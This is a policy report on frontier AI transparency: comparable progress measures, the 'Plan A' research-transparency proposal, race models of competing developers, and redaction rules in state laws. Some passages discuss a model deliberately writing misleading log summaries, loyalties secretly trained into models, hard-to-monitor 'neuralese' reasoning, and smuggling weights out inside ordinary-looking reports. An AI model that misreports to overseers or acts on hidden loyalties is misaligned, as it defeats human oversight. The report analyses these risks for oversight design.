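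METR calculated from OpenAI's record that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR noted that standard scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as companies use more computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

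The sevenfold figure for OpenAI describes how fast a prediction error is falling, while METR's twofold figure for Anthropic describes performance on tasks. A small reduction in prediction error might bring a large gain in useful ability or hardly any, so the figures don't show that OpenAI is accelerating three and a half times as much as Anthropic.

Loss is still a better candidate for a shared measure than most of the others, because it has an exact definition and does not rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. But companies would have to measure it on the same text, because some kinds of text are much easier to predict than others. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, which its rivals don't have.

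They would also have to allow for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.8 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predicted the passage equally well, but the second model's published loss would be 25 percent higher. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference.

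### Measures that outsiders could compare

None of the published figures can be compared across companies yet. Some could be if a regulator standardized the choices that each company now makes for itself.

| Measure | What a company can choose now | What would make it comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The test text and how to divide it | The same secret text for everyone, scored per character |
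| Share of computing power for autonomous work | What counts as autonomous | One definition, checked against usage records |
| Share of changes that need a human | What counts as a change, and as needing help | One definition, with an auditor checking a sample |
| Code merged per engineer | The starting year and which engineers to count | Very little, since longer code isn't better code |
| Staff estimates of productivity | Whom to ask, the wording and how to treat missing answers | One survey, run by an outsider at every company |
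| Speed-up in capabilities | The benchmarks, the baseline and which models to include | Fixed benchmarks and dates, with internal models included |

The share of computing power used for autonomous work is the most promising measure for a regulator, because a company's machines already record which jobs they run. But autonomous work is hard to define. If one company counts a job as autonomous after an hour without human input and another only after a day, the first will appear more automated even if both work in the same way. ARI proposes setting the broad categories in law and leaving the measurement rules to a regulator, which could update them as research methods change.

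An evaluator could measure pretraining loss by running every company's base model on the same collection of unpublished text. The text would have to stay secret, because a company that trained on it could lower its loss without improving its model. The measurement wouldn't cover abilities that models gain from later training. The evaluator also couldn't tell from it why the loss had fallen, since more computing power, better data and AI-designed methods can all reduce it. To separate these causes, the evaluator would need to know at least how much computing power each training run had used. In the 2025 transparency index, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic satisfied any of the indicators on computing power.

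## The proposal to open all frontier research to the public

The AI Futures Project proposes total research transparency, under which frontier developers would reveal nearly all their code, documentation and experiments while the work was still going on. Kokotajlo wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Anyone could then examine the research itself, whereas a regulator that collects standardized figures has to decide in advance what to measure.

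The proposal is part of Plan A, a scenario for the years up to 2040 that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The announcement, *AI 2040*, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to limit how fast AI improves. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

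The proposal combines openness with a severe restriction on AI development. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July, Kokotajlo listed four principles: slow AI progress down, open the research, spread AI among many companies and countries, and keep the progress reversible in case the deal collapses. In the scenario, Congress also passes a transparency law in 2027, before any deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that such a law would matter but wouldn't change the basic situation, because the companies would be "still in a race".

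*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the limit would work. The two governments would track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, move them to data centres that each side could inspect, and control where new chips went. They would then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together, stopping in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. Researchers would then spend years learning how to make more powerful AI safe. The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

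### How the data centres would work

The plan separates the computers that serve customers from those that researchers use. Inference data centres run finished models, including chatbots and most AI agents. Anyone can send them requests, but they can return only the outputs of approved models. Research data centres are for training runs and experiments. Technology companies would still own and operate them, while American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure that each company logged its work.

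Information from the research data centres would go into three databases:

- **The hidden internal database** holds model weights, the internal signals a model produces as it runs, some training settings and much of the training data. Nobody can view its contents directly, including the company's own researchers.
- **The visible internal database** holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that models write down. People have to be inside the security boundary to read it directly.
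- **The public database** records all the information that enters or leaves, including what company researchers do on the machines and whatever members of the public have asked to see.

Members of the public could also buy computing time inside a research data centre and get the same access as a frontier company's staff. Suppose a university researcher suspects that a new training method teaches models to conceal their reasoning. She could read the code, test copies of the model saved before and after the company applied the method, and publish her results. Today she would need the company's cooperation at every step, and even METR, which had the cooperation of the companies it worked with, could publish only what they did not redact.

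Most conversations with chatbots would stay outside this system. Companies would have to log riskier uses, such as designing robots or chip-making equipment, or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics. Models that worked on AI research would run only inside the research data centres.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan's privacy protections as thin. AI use with a firm guarantee that companies keep no records would be capped at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. The cap for use without that guarantee would be a million times higher. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use were private.

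### What a limit of one megabyte per second protects

Everything that leaves a research data centre for the public would pass through a channel limited to about one megabyte per second. Readers would bid for space on it in a continuous auction. A copy of whatever they extracted would go into a free online database that anyone could read.

The limit exists mainly to stop people from stealing model weights, which are very large files. One terabyte of weights would fill the entire channel for more than a week:

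10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A thief would have to outbid every other reader for all that time without raising suspicion. Using only 1 percent of the channel would attract less attention, but the theft would take more than three years.

Smaller models are easier to steal because there is less data to copy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting frontier AI, says in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that the weights of a frontier model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. Stealing 300 gigabytes over a channel that carries about 1 megabyte per second would take three and a half days, or nearly a year if the thief could use only 1 percent of the channel. MIRI notes that Anthropic already limits outgoing data as part of its security.

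Alexander writes that stealing a model over the network would take decades. For a one-terabyte model, that is true only if the thief can use a tiny part of the channel's capacity, about 0.16 percent for a theft lasting 20 years. The protection therefore depends on both the bandwidth limit and how much disguised traffic the monitors would miss.

The public copy would help people notice an obvious theft, because anyone could examine the traffic. But it could also help a careful thief, who could hide pieces of a model inside ordinary-looking reports. The database would preserve those reports, and an accomplice could download them just as millions of innocent readers would.

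The limit of one megabyte per second gives no real protection to anything small. Ten megabytes of training code could be sent out in ten seconds, and the channel could carry about 4.3 million 20-kilobyte reports a day. This is intentional, since almost all algorithms are expected to become public immediately under the plan. But some of the training settings meant to stay secret might fit in a few kilobytes, so only the access rules would protect them. Finished weights must also be sent to the inference data centres over a much faster connection, where the limit doesn't apply.

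The channel is too narrow to carry the full logs of a large research centre, so outsiders would often have to ask an AI inside the centre to search the logs and summarize what it found. A model could deliberately write a misleading summary, so outsiders would need to compare summaries by different companies' models and check samples of the original logs.

### Four levels of openness

The AI Futures Project compared its preferred design with three others. It describes its estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak as very rough, and it would like security experts to replace them.

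| Option | What leaves the research data centres | Who can judge a safety case | Algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | Anyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, finished weights and the researchers themselves | People inside, and the public as far as redactions allow | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished weights | People inside | About 14% |
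| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale research stops | Nobody needs to | None |

Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site but go home at night. Auditors from both countries watch them and write reports, parts of which the public may see. Most leaks would come from memory, since a researcher can often remember a new method well enough to describe it.

Algorithmic security closes that gap by requiring researchers and auditors to live on site, with no way to send information out. Everyone else then has to trust the auditors. A shutdown needs much less inspection, because governments only have to confirm that nobody is using large numbers of chips for AI research. The scenario includes a shutdown of about six months in 2029.

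Even total openness would leak only two-thirds of the progress, because some advances are enormous datasets that would stay hidden. The estimate that filtered transparency would leak 47 percent is more surprising. If it is roughly right, guards and redactions would keep only another fifth of the progress secret, and the public would lose its direct view of the research. Algorithmic security would keep far more secret, but the group doubts that anyone could make it work.

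The choice depends on whether one worries more about secret AI projects or about bad regulation. The AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation, so it accepts the extra leaks.

### What openness is supposed to achieve

A government that wants to know whether a new training method is safe has to ask experts at the company it is trying to regulate, because few others have the evidence. Sharing the evidence with rival companies would help, since they would readily point out each other's recklessness, but they might all resist a rule that applied to the whole industry. If the evidence were public, academics, nonprofits and courts could also examine it and judge whether a regulator was punishing a company because its model was dangerous or because officials disliked its politics.

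Openness would also let many more people work on alignment. Only a small fraction of the people with the necessary skills now have access to the latest models, and the rest could rent computing time and run experiments.

The group's most ambitious claim is that openness would weaken the race between companies. The group gives the example of neuralese, the unreadable form of thinking that METR asked companies about. A company may prefer readable reasoning because people can monitor it, but still develop neuralese in case a rival gets there first. If all research were open, the company would see a rival's attempt immediately and could copy whatever worked, so neither would gain much by going first. But under filtered transparency, the first company to succeed could keep its advantage, which would give it a reason to persuade regulators that neuralese was safe.

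A commenter discussing *AI 2040 Plan A* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, thought this argument neglects the advantage of being first to use a method. A few months' lead could still win customers, even if everyone could eventually copy the product.

The transformer's history is another reason for doubt. Google published this design, which underlies today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. Sharing methods removes one motive for finding new ones but helps everyone who is still looking for them. If openness would speed up alignment research by bringing in more people, it could speed up capabilities research for the same reason. The AI Futures Project relies on the US-China limit to prevent this.

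Openness should help enforce the limit. A company planning a forbidden training run might learn what a small team of government auditors usually checks and design the run to look innocent, but it couldn't predict every analysis that thousands of outsiders might try.

The proposal should also make it harder to train hidden loyalties into a model. A company or government could secretly train a widely used model to favour its interests, perhaps only in a crisis. If every step of training left a public record, investigators could trace the model's behaviour back to its source. The AI Futures Project thinks this would almost eliminate the threat, but its design leaves a large gap. In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the group's members acknowledged that most of the training data would sit in the hidden database, where only AIs could fully audit it. Someone who wanted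 to plant a loyalty would probably hide it in that data.

According to the response, code and data are much easier to audit than weights, which are still uninterpretable numbers. One commenter said he would rather have the weights, because researchers have more techniques for studying a finished model than for predicting its behaviour from how a company trained it. Outsiders could use some of those techniques inside a research data centre, but they could never study the model on their own machines.

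Cotra made perhaps the strongest case for the proposal in Planned Obsolescence, after her experience with METR's questionnaires. She thinks total openness would make rules much easier to write and enforce. Scientists wouldn't have to guess which facts would turn out to matter, and could discuss the evidence with anyone from the first day, so they would agree sooner about which practices were dangerous.

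Rules could then be less precise. A conventional regulator would have to define how much is too much to hold companies to their stated aim of not training too hard on their models' reasoning. If everyone could watch the training, Cotra argues, informed outsiders could object as soon as a company violated the spirit of that aim. She expects researchers at competing companies to be especially useful because they have the expertise and a reason to complain. This would work better for public pressure than for fines, since a court would still need to know what the limit was.

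### What a secret project would gain

The main drawback of openness is that it would help anyone developing AI in secret. The AI Futures Project expects a secret effort to have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. In the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, it estimated an around 10 percent chance that such an effort would produce AI matching top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

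Better methods reduce the computing power that a given capability requires, so leaked methods would gradually make up for a secret project's shortage of chips. Suppose the project has one-thirtieth of the computing power it needs, acquires no more chips and discovers nothing itself. The requirement must halve about 4.9 times to close the gap, because 2^4.9 ≈ 30. If the open laboratories halve the requirement every year and 67 percent of their progress leaks, the project reaches where the laboratories were at the start in 4.9 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 7 years.

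| Option | One halving a year | One halving every three years |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 7 years | 22 years |
| Filtered transparency | 10 years | 31 years |
| Algorithmic security | 35 years | 105 years |

The group's leak estimates are less exact than these figures suggest, but the figures show what its recommendation depends on. With fast progress, switching from total openness to filtered transparency would gain only three years. Slowing research on new methods to a third of its speed would gain 15 years, even with total openness. If the slowdown failed, algorithmic security would offer much better protection than either total openness or filtered transparency.

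Plan A therefore tries to prevent new secrets rather than guard them. Regulators would steer companies towards improving their AI mainly through larger training runs. Where companies did improve their methods, regulators would favour advances that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training exercises.

Someone might still discover a method so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. Controlling large data centres would then achieve little, and an open research community might publish the method before anyone could stop it. Governments could restrict what researchers tell each other, as they do with nuclear weapons design. Kokotajlo is open to this if the political will exists, but he worries that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. They would also be unstable, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew the method,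 each could use it secretly and would have to wonder whether the other was already doing so.

The AI Futures Project estimates a 50 percent chance, roughly, that the deal will collapse or seriously weaken before 2040, so the plan also needs to work tolerably well in that case. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which sets out an objection by the researcher Tom Davidson, warns that computing power would keep growing while the deal held, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

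The plan calls for building new data centres where the other side can destroy them, or giving the other side a switch that disables them. Governments can't do anything similar with published methods. A government that starts with filtered transparency can open up later, but one that starts with total openness can't take back what people have learned. One commenter on the Alignment Forum considered this a reason to prefer policies that governments can amend. Another feared that new methods could make existing open-weight models, which anyone can already download and modify, dangerously capable. A limit on future training runs wouldn't remove those copies.

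### Companies and governments with something to lose

Cotra doubts that the world will adopt total research transparency, because governments would have to force some of the most powerful companies in history to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to sacrifice much of its lead over China. She expects an auditor-based system instead, which she calls "Plan A- or B+", and sees METR's work as a prototype for it. The AI Futures Project also expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to resist the proposal.

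Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that compulsory disclosure would reduce companies' incentive to develop new algorithms. The group agreed that it would, but called this "a feature, not a bug", because nobody can undo a discovery. Krier also warned that the plan would give governments tools for repression. The group replied that the US government can already see inside American data centres, and that openness would let the public and other countries see inside too. This is a good answer about research, but it doesn't address the monitoring of customers.

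Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who disagreed with parts of the plan but loved its push for transparency and wide access. It also quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology. If he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, he would be closer to the plan's supporters, because every alternative seems even more naive to him. Much of the dispute over costs depends on how likely a catastrophe is, since destroying the value of trade secrets is a reasonable loss to accept to avoid a catastrophe, but a very large one if the catastrophe was never likely.

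Under total openness, companies may stop looking for problems they would have to reveal. Narrower disclosure rules also carry this risk, but total openness would increase it, because everyone could see embarrassing test results that filtered transparency would show only to auditors and perhaps some competitors. The AI Futures Project admits that its proposal might encourage "safety theater" for this reason. Outsiders could run many of the embarrassing tests themselves, which would limit the damage. But a company's engineers know best where its models are likely to fail, and they might avoid testing for those failures.

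### How open research would lead to a ban

The scenario illustrates the purpose of openness with an example. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job from small amounts of data. Because all research is open, companies and nonprofits around the world notice at once. The method could be very profitable, but safety cases at that point depend on testing a model before its release, and a model that kept learning could acquire untested abilities.

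Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators and outside assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two countries' leaders, who bargain with, threaten and yell at each other. China finally agrees to ban the method if the United States does too.

In this story, openness gives both sides the evidence, but stopping the research takes a political agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for reaching such agreements. Trade treaties, by contrast, set out how their members will settle disputes. Under Plan A each country could cripple the other's computers, and its leaders would want to know how disagreements would be resolved before accepting that risk. Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and considered even the loose version a significant improvement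 on the present. His reply is more convincing about openness than about the treaty, because public evidence would help negotiators under almost any procedure, while a government has good reason not to risk its economy on a procedure that hasn't been written.

The evidence might also support a stronger restriction than the one the group recommends. According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it could produce findings that persuade world leaders to shut down frontier research.

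In the comments on the group's response to Krier, one member wrote that total research transparency is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A". The deal could still work with filtered transparency, as long as each government saw enough of the other's data centres to verify the limit. Total openness without the limit would let every company copy the newest methods without requiring any of them to slow down. Kokotajlo has since put even more emphasis on restriction, telling Lawfare that the scenario should probably have had serious domestic regulation before the deal, partly because China would be more likely to accept rules that the United States had already imposed on itself.

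## What rival developers do when they can see each other's progress

When a frontier developer discloses its progress, its rivals may hurry to catch up, or they may slow down if they see that the developer has slowed down. Formal models of such races suggest that the response depends on what rivals can see. A company may take more risks if it knows a rival is close behind, but it may also stop if it learns quickly and reliably that a rival has stopped.

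### Why knowing a rival's ability can add danger

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

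A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at full enmity losing the race is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, abilities up to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
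| Half enmity, abilities up to 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Half enmity, abilities up to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The first column is unrealistic today because companies test their own models constantly. In the top two rows, the danger is more than twice as high when abilities are public as when each team knows only its own. A team that knows only its own ability cuts safety when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When abilities are public, even a very able leader cuts safety if its rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

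The bottom row shows the opposite result, for teams that can make up for any lack of ability by abandoning safety and that mind losing less. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in such cases and to keep it private when ability or enmity is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck play a part, unlike models in which the highest score always wins, however small the lead. It finds that a race is safer when rivals know each other's progress than when each knows only its own, unless small leads usually decide the race. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety to win when they learn that they are close. Luck weakens the incentive to cut safety, because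 doing so no longer guarantees a win. In the paper's plotted example, knowing each other's progress becomes more dangerous than not knowing it at about the point where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

The historical examples are suggestive but not decisive. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles to its 40. But it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it discovered the mistake. Sputnik is a better example of the danger of publicity. Its launch showed that the race was close, and the American government, which had let its own satellite project fall behind, made the project a priority and launched a satellite four months later.

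Leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so publishing their models' abilities would mostly reveal close races. Whether revealing this is dangerous depends on how much a few months' lead is worth, which nobody has measured.

### Openness and the size of the lead

Publishing research can also shrink a developer's lead. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if all developers can use the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data. More developers then work close to the frontier, and the leader has less time to be careful.

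He gives the example of a safety method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of an AI system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would have to give up first place, possibly to someone less careful. A similar problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one, because only a developer with a large lead can use the slower system and stay ahead.

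Openness may remove the reward for finding a dangerous new method first, as the AI Futures Project claims. But once one company found such a method, all of them would have it, and none could easily put off using it.

Bostrom objects to some kinds of openness more than others. He considers sharing safety techniques clearly good, as long as it reveals little else. He also favours openness about a developer's goals, since rivals who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to rush. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. His objection therefore applies much more to publishing training code than to publishing a safety framework or safety test results.

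### A race in which both firms can stop

None of this allows a company to respond to a rival's restraint. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed that a joint pause would be better but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models why companies with these preferences might keep racing.

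Two firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. Each firm's profits rise with its own level of technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's level of technology. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

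Each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Once one has stopped, the other weighs the proportional gain in profits from advancing a little further against the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. It should continue while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal.

For example, let each firm advance one level a year, starting from zero, with these profits and risks:

annual profit = exp(0.2 × own level − 0.1 × rival's level)

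hazard in year t = 0.02t

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 20 percent a year, so a firm racing alone would stop when the annual risk rate, 0.02t, reaches 0.2, at year 10. Continuing to year 11 would multiply its profits by about 1.22, but the firm would have an 81 percent chance of surviving the year. Since 1.22 × 0.81 ≈ 0.99, the extra year would slightly reduce its expected profits.

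If both firms are still racing at year 10, each knows that its rival will see it stop and will then stop too. Neither gains by going further. Before year 10, a firm that stopped would have to watch its rival carry on to year 10 without it, so neither stops early. Both therefore stop at year 10. The chance that they have avoided disaster by then is

exp(−0.01 × 10²) = e^−1 ≈ 37%

One further year would reduce it to e^−1.21, or about 30 percent.

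Visibility has prevented a worse outcome, but this one is still terrible, even for the firms. When both advance together, each gains 20 percent a year from its own progress and loses 10 percent to its rival's, for a net gain of 10 percent. Both would do best if they stopped together when the yearly risk of disaster, 0.02t, equals that net gain. This happens at year 5, when they would have a 78 percent chance of having avoided disaster. But neither will stop alone at year 5, however well it can see the other. A binding agreement or a law could stop them both, and a government that also counted the harm to everyone else would want them to stop even sooner.

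With other profit functions, the firms may stop at different times, somewhat before the limit. But at least one always goes as far as a firm would if its rival had made no progress.

### Slow news and rivals who might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. A firm that stops first then loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, one equilibrium is for both firms to race forever, which makes disaster certain. In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing its own plan alone. There is also an equilibrium in which both firms stop.

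If news of each other's progress arrives quickly, both firms eventually stop. But each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may go past the limit while they wait. As the delay in news gets shorter, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

The critical delay can be many years long. In the main numerical example, a year of racing has a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. A milder case has a constant hazard of 0.3 a year, the same profit function as in the worked example, and firms that discount future profits at 15 percent a year. The critical delay is then just under seven years. AI companies would probably learn that a rival had stopped training much sooner than that, so slow news alone doesn't explain why they keep racing.

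Distrust is a more serious obstacle. In the final version of the model, each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. With the paper's high hazard and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- **Low trust, below about 9 percent.** Every equilibrium ends in disaster, because stopping first is too likely to achieve nothing.
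- **Intermediate trust, from about 9 to 17 percent.** Willing firms may stop together at once, or they may race forever. Neither will stop without expecting the other to stop at the same time.
- **High trust, above about 17 percent.** Stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the chance that two willing firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises. If the odds that a rival is willing are twice the threshold odds, that chance is at most one in four.

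These thresholds are low only because racing is almost suicidal in the example. In the milder case, a firm must believe there is at least a 21 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, even if it can observe the rival instantly. With an average delay of one year, the threshold rises to 33 percent.

Faster monitoring can at first make cooperation harder. Two firms that plan to stop on the same date are both tempted to keep going until they have confirmed that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for confirmation is dangerous, because a firm may keep risking disaster long after its rival has stopped. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less dangerous and therefore more tempting, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

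Very fast news solves this problem differently, because a firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow almost immediately. In the paper's example, two firms that put the chance of a willing rival at about 8 percent can stop together if news takes more than 28 months on average. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 7 months, cooperation becomes possible again. This reversal occurs only when firms put that chance between about 7 and 12 percent, so it is a weak argument against better monitoring in general, but a modest improvement in monitoring may not help firms that deeply distrust each other.

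In his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark read the model as support for verified transparency. But an inspector who confirms that a company is still racing can't tell its rival whether the company would stop if the rival stopped first.

A company that slows down at its own expense gives some evidence that it is willing to restrain development. Anthropic did this when it delayed a training run in November, and OpenAI then echoed its call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI's support for guardrails is weaker evidence than a matching delay would have been, because it costs much less.

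### When firms can choose their speed

Real companies can slow down without stopping, and can speed up again later. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published a second model that allows both. It appeared in September, shortly after Amodei called for the industry to pace its work. Each firm chooses any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and the danger continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

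If both firms start level with safety research, they can avoid risk by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. Whether they will depends on the hazard of racing. Suppose the profit function is the same as before, the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, and safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both pace. If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, the extra growth is worth more to the firms than the risk, and they won't pace permanently.

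A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more than it would if both slowed, because only its own progress suffers. Halving its speed lowers its annual growth by 10 percentage points. If the hazard is between 5 and 10 percent, pacing and unconditional racing are therefore both equilibria. Each firm prefers mutual pacing but would race against a rival that always raced. Above 10 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not.

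Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms then give up less speed by pacing. If safety research advanced at 80 percent of the firms' maximum speed, the cutoffs would be 2 and 4 percent.

In the middle range, each firm can keep its rival pacing by threatening to race forever if it sees the rival speed up. This threat works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing, and companies often keep new models internal for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore include a fixed lag in their model between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival learns of the capability only when it is deployed. With a two-year lag, a cheating firm could double its speed and build a lead worth a year of racing before its rival responded.

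The table applies their formulas to this example, again with future profits discounted at 15 percent a year.

| Hazard when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None is short enough |
| 5.2% | 5 months |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Visibility matters most when the danger is just large enough for both firms to prefer pacing. At higher hazards, the firms have good reason to pace even if they learn about each other late. At lower hazards, visibility can't help, although the public may still be in great danger. A hazard of 4 percent a year adds up to a 55 percent chance of disaster over 20 years, and firms that cared only about profits would accept that risk even if they could see all of each other's work.

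Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking a company's internal research. A rival needs to know only whether the company is still pacing itself, and an evaluator could confirm this without revealing the company's methods. Publishing the research would reveal them, which Bostrom feared would narrow the leader's advantage.

Measuring a company's speed would be harder than confirming that it had stopped. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up differed by more than a factor of two, so an evaluator could struggle to tell a company working at half speed from one working at full speed.

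### What the results depend on

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms. The main result about perfect monitoring extends to more firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see this and stop too. Trust is harder to extend, because one unwilling rival would be enough to keep the danger going. If a company has five rivals and thinks each one independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all five are willing is only 59 percent.

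The models also assume that a disaster ends both firms' profits, which gives even a selfish firm a reason to be careful. Many AI disasters could kill people without destroying the company responsible. If only half of all disasters ended the firms' profits, the two firms in the first example would count only half the hazard and stop at year 20 instead of year 10, with about a 2 percent chance of avoiding every disaster until then. Liability for the harm, or any concern for the public, would lead firms to stop sooner.

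*Racing to Ruin* depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a version in which existing technology remains dangerous. Stopping then keeps the hazard from growing but doesn't remove it, so a firm compares its gain with the growth in the hazard instead of its level. With a 15 percent discount rate, the firms in the first example would never stop. Models already in use can still be misused after training ends, so reality probably lies between the two versions.

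Finally, both firms in the model know the hazard and agree on it, which is far from true in AI. A firm that saw no danger would behave exactly like the type that never stops. Smaller disagreements have less obvious effects. Suppose that in the first example one firm correctly believes the hazard is 0.02t, while the other thinks it is a quarter as large. Each firm can see what the other does and knows what the other believes.

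The cautious firm would like both firms to stop by year 10. But if it stopped then, the sceptical firm would continue alone until year 40, when its own estimate of the hazard reached 20 percent. Keeping pace adds no risk and protects the cautious firm's profits, so it continues too. The sceptical firm knows that its rival will stop as soon as it does, so it can choose the date that suits it best. It chooses year 20, when its estimate of the hazard reaches 10 percent, the same as each firm's gain when both advance. The chance of reaching year 20 without a disaster is about 2 percent.

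Better evidence about the danger could change this outcome. If published test results persuaded the sceptical firm that the danger was even half as large as its rival believed, both firms would stop at year 10. Faster monitoring would not change the outcome, because the firms already see each other's progress perfectly.

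## What developers may keep secret, and why

A developer that wants to convince a sceptical rival of a danger has to show its evidence, but some of that evidence could also help a competitor, a thief or a terrorist. Disclosure laws therefore let companies withhold some information, usually on grounds of trade secrets, security, public safety or privacy. Each can be a good reason for secrecy, but companies sometimes also use it to hide embarrassing results.

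### Who decides what to remove

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. California's SB 53 allows redactions for the same reasons. The developer decides what is necessary, and no official has to approve the redactions. In the published version, the developer must say what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

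This list is narrower than the one Anthropic proposed in 2025, which included "confidential business information", a phrase that could cover almost anything a company wants to keep secret.

Neither state law expressly lets a regulator read the removed passages. New York's legislature originally passed a version that did. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the attorney general could have seen the full safety protocol on request, and developers would have had to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. The final law has neither provision. An attorney general can still sue a large developer for publishing a document that doesn't comply, and could demand the missing text during the case. But someone would first have to suspect an abuse from the redacted document.

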